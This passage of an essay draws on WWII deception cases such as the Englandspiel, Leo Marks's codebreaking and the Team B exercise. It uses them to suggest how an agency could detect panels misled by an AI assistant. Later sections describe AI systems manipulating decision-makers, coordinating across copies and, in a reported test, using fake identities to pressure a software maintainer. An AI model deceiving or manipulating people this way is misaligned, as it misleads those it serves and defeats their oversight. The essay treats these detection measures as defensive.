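The Germans used the same technique against Britain in the occupied Netherlands, in what became known as the *Englandspiel*, or England game. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage behind enemy lines, parachuted in agents with radio operators to report back. Each operator had security checks, small signals agreed in advance that he would include in his messages while he was free. If the Germans caught him and made him transmit, he could warn London by omitting the check or getting it wrong.

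Hubert Lauwers landed in November 1941, and the Germans captured him early the following March. They made him send messages to London, but he was confident that SOE would spot his false security check, according to The Independent's report on SOE's released records. SOE did not, and soon told him to expect another agent, who arrived on 27 March. Malcher (2021) reports in *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* that after some 18 months, 56 agents had parachuted into German hands, and the Germans had shot down 11 aircraft carrying supplies to a resistance network they controlled. They later executed 47 of the captured agents, according to Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of a memoir by Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr officer in charge.

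Historians and officials have offered several reasons for London's failure. The Spectator (1953) reports that a Dutch government enquiry left some suspicion of treachery at SOE's headquarters. The Independent blames poor leadership of SOE's Dutch section. Van der Mandele, a Dutch economist, suggests tunnel vision, a reluctance to consider alternatives to one's beliefs, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans controlled their radios. But TracesOfWar's *England game* records that the same kind of warning worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which broke off contact when a captured operator left out his check.

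A frightened or hurried operator might honestly forget his check, so one omission need not have alarmed anyone, but repeated omissions would have been stronger evidence of capture. Suppose free operators forget the check in one message in ten, captured operators omit it from nine in ten, and London thinks there is a 5% chance that the Germans have captured a particular operator. After one missing check the chance is 32%, and after three in a row it is about 97%. The 97% figure assumes that a free operator's lapses are independent of each other. A careless operator might forget every time, so London would also have needed a record of how he behaved in training.

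SOE's Dutch section had a strong interest in believing that its agents were free. According to Malcher, it thought it had 62 underground networks and that all was going well. Each time it explained away a warning, it sent more people, which presumably made the next warning harder to accept. An agency that had already announced a panel's verdict would be under similar pressure to dismiss warnings. It could protect itself a little by deciding beforehand how many warning signs would stop a decision, and by giving someone who had not worked with the panel the power to stop it.

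### Messages with too few mistakes

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed that none of the messages from the Netherlands was unreadable because of a coding mistake. Agents elsewhere often made such mistakes when they encoded a message in a hurry, and London then could not read it. *The lighter side of sabotage* (Rouse, 1998), a review of Marks's memoir, puts the share of unreadable messages in early 1943 at 20%. Marks suspected that the Dutch messages were being encoded under German supervision, by agents who did not fear discovery.

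If one message in five is normally unreadable, the chance of receiving twenty readable ones in a row is about 1% (0.8²⁰), and the chance of fifty is about one in 70,000. But Marks would also have had to consider whether the Dutch agents were more careful than others. If only one in twenty of their messages was normally unreadable, the chance of fifty readable ones in a row would be about 8%. The absence of errors was a good reason to investigate further, but not quite the proof it seems in hindsight.

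According to Malcher, Marks investigated further by sending the Netherlands a message that only a trained codebreaker could read. An ordinary agent would have asked London to repeat it, but nobody did. German operators also habitually ended their transmissions with HH, for "Heil Hitler". Marks had a message sent with the same ending, and the operator at the other end immediately replied with HH.

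This account rests heavily on Marks's memoir and later interviews, which present him as having been right. Malcher himself warns against relying on one person's recollections. The Los Angeles Times' *British Code Master of WWII Is Haunted by Successes, Failures* reports that Marks said it took him two years to persuade his superiors and that he felt guilty for not going directly to Churchill.

The agency could borrow the idea behind the unreadable message by leaving a page out of one panel's file, or including a table whose columns don't add up, and seeing whether anyone asks about it. If nobody did, that would suggest that the members were not reading the file themselves, perhaps because an AI assistant was summarising it for them. The test would not detect a member who had read every page and been misled, because that member would also ask about the missing page. The agency could also check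 whether a panel's written reasons are suspiciously clean. Six people who work through nine hundred pages usually misread something or leave an objection unresolved, so if the reasons show no sign of either, someone or something else may have written them.

In August 1943, two captured agents escaped from the Germans and told London what had happened, but officials there did not believe them and imprisoned them, according to The Independent's *Blunders behind enemy lines*, another review of Marks's memoir. By then, the false agents had a better reputation than the real ones.

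According to an official British history of SOE, written after the war and reproduced on Englandspiel.eu, SOE afterwards replaced the head of the Dutch section, and when flights resumed in March 1944 it dropped agents "blind", with nobody on the ground to meet them. This made the agents' work harder, but they no longer depended on people the Germans might control. The Germans still caught four of the first six within about two months. An agency that suspected all its panels could similarly start a new one with separate staff and freshly gathered evidence, and with no help from anyone who had worked with the others.

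### Counterfeit independent sources

Giskes expected London to check its agents' reports against other sources, so he supplied those as well. He planted articles in the Dutch press about invented acts of sabotage and blew up a barge full of junk on the river at Rotterdam. He also let some British airmen escape through Spain, secretly accompanied by German agents. Time describes all this as a way of producing results that London would hear about independently. London could have confirmed that the explosion happened and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

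An AI system could do this with less effort, as the politician's adviser does in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who could easily have mistaken them for separate people.

Counting sources is therefore a poor check unless someone finds out where each one got its information. If three outside experts write to a panel about the same flaw, an investigator should confirm that all three exist and ask each how they learned of it. The essay about the politician recommends that governments avoid large shared memory banks, to make it harder for copies of one AI in different departments to coordinate. For an agency whose panels use the same assistant, this would mean preventing anything the assistant learned from one panel from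 reaching another. Separate memories would not remove any bias that the copies acquired in training.

### Two teams with the same intelligence

In a 1976 American exercise, two teams reached sharply different conclusions, although nobody had turned any of their members. Critics of the CIA thought it was underestimating the Soviet Union, and its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to a comparison. Government analysts, called Team A, prepared their usual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Three panels of outside experts, together called Team B, used the same secret intelligence to study missile accuracy, air defences and Soviet strategic aims.

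The panel on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, caused most of the controversy. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that government analysts had missed this by assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. The organisers had deliberately chosen members with a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions, so some of the disagreement existed before the panel reviewed any evidence. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of expert opinion.

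The panel's view also influenced how it interpreted missing evidence. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might already have deployed one in secret. Someone who reasons this way can fit almost any evidence to their view. An investigator comparing two panels could ask each one, before it sees the evidence, what finding would change its mind, and then check its written reasons for this pattern.

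Team B did badly on numbers that people could later check. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real figure was less than half that. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former intelligence analyst, concluded that nearly all of its specific criticisms of the official estimates were wrong. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet aims, which is much harder to test than a count of aircraft. Team A was also partly wrong, since a CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates had overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. An agency that averaged the views of two such groups would have been further from the truth than the more moderate group was.

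### Why a misled panel member is not a double agent

Most of the agents in the wartime and Cuban cases knew whom they were working for, so investigators could look for what they were hiding. Masterman describes a spy who claims to have escaped across France. His interrogator asks about the ferry at a certain river, and the spy invents a ferryman, though anyone who had made the journey would know that there was a bridge. A panel member whom an AI assistant has misled doesn't need to invent anything. Her account will stand up to questioning because she remembers real documents and real meetings.

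A member who has been misled can't warn anyone, as Lauwers tried to, because she doesn't know anything is wrong. Security checks would still be useful if someone were threatening or blackmailing a member. The agency could agree a harmless phrase with each member, to include in her written reasons as long as she was acting freely. But the phrase would not be evidence that she hadn't been misled.

In other ways a sincere person is easier to investigate than a spy. She has no reason to destroy her notes or protect whoever influenced her, and she may be as keen as the agency to find out what happened. Investigators can ask her to go back through everything she read and mark where her opinion began to change. She may not remember this accurately, so they should compare her answer with her prior record and any logs the assistant kept. A spy service could rarely investigate this thoroughly when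 it could reach an agent only by radio.
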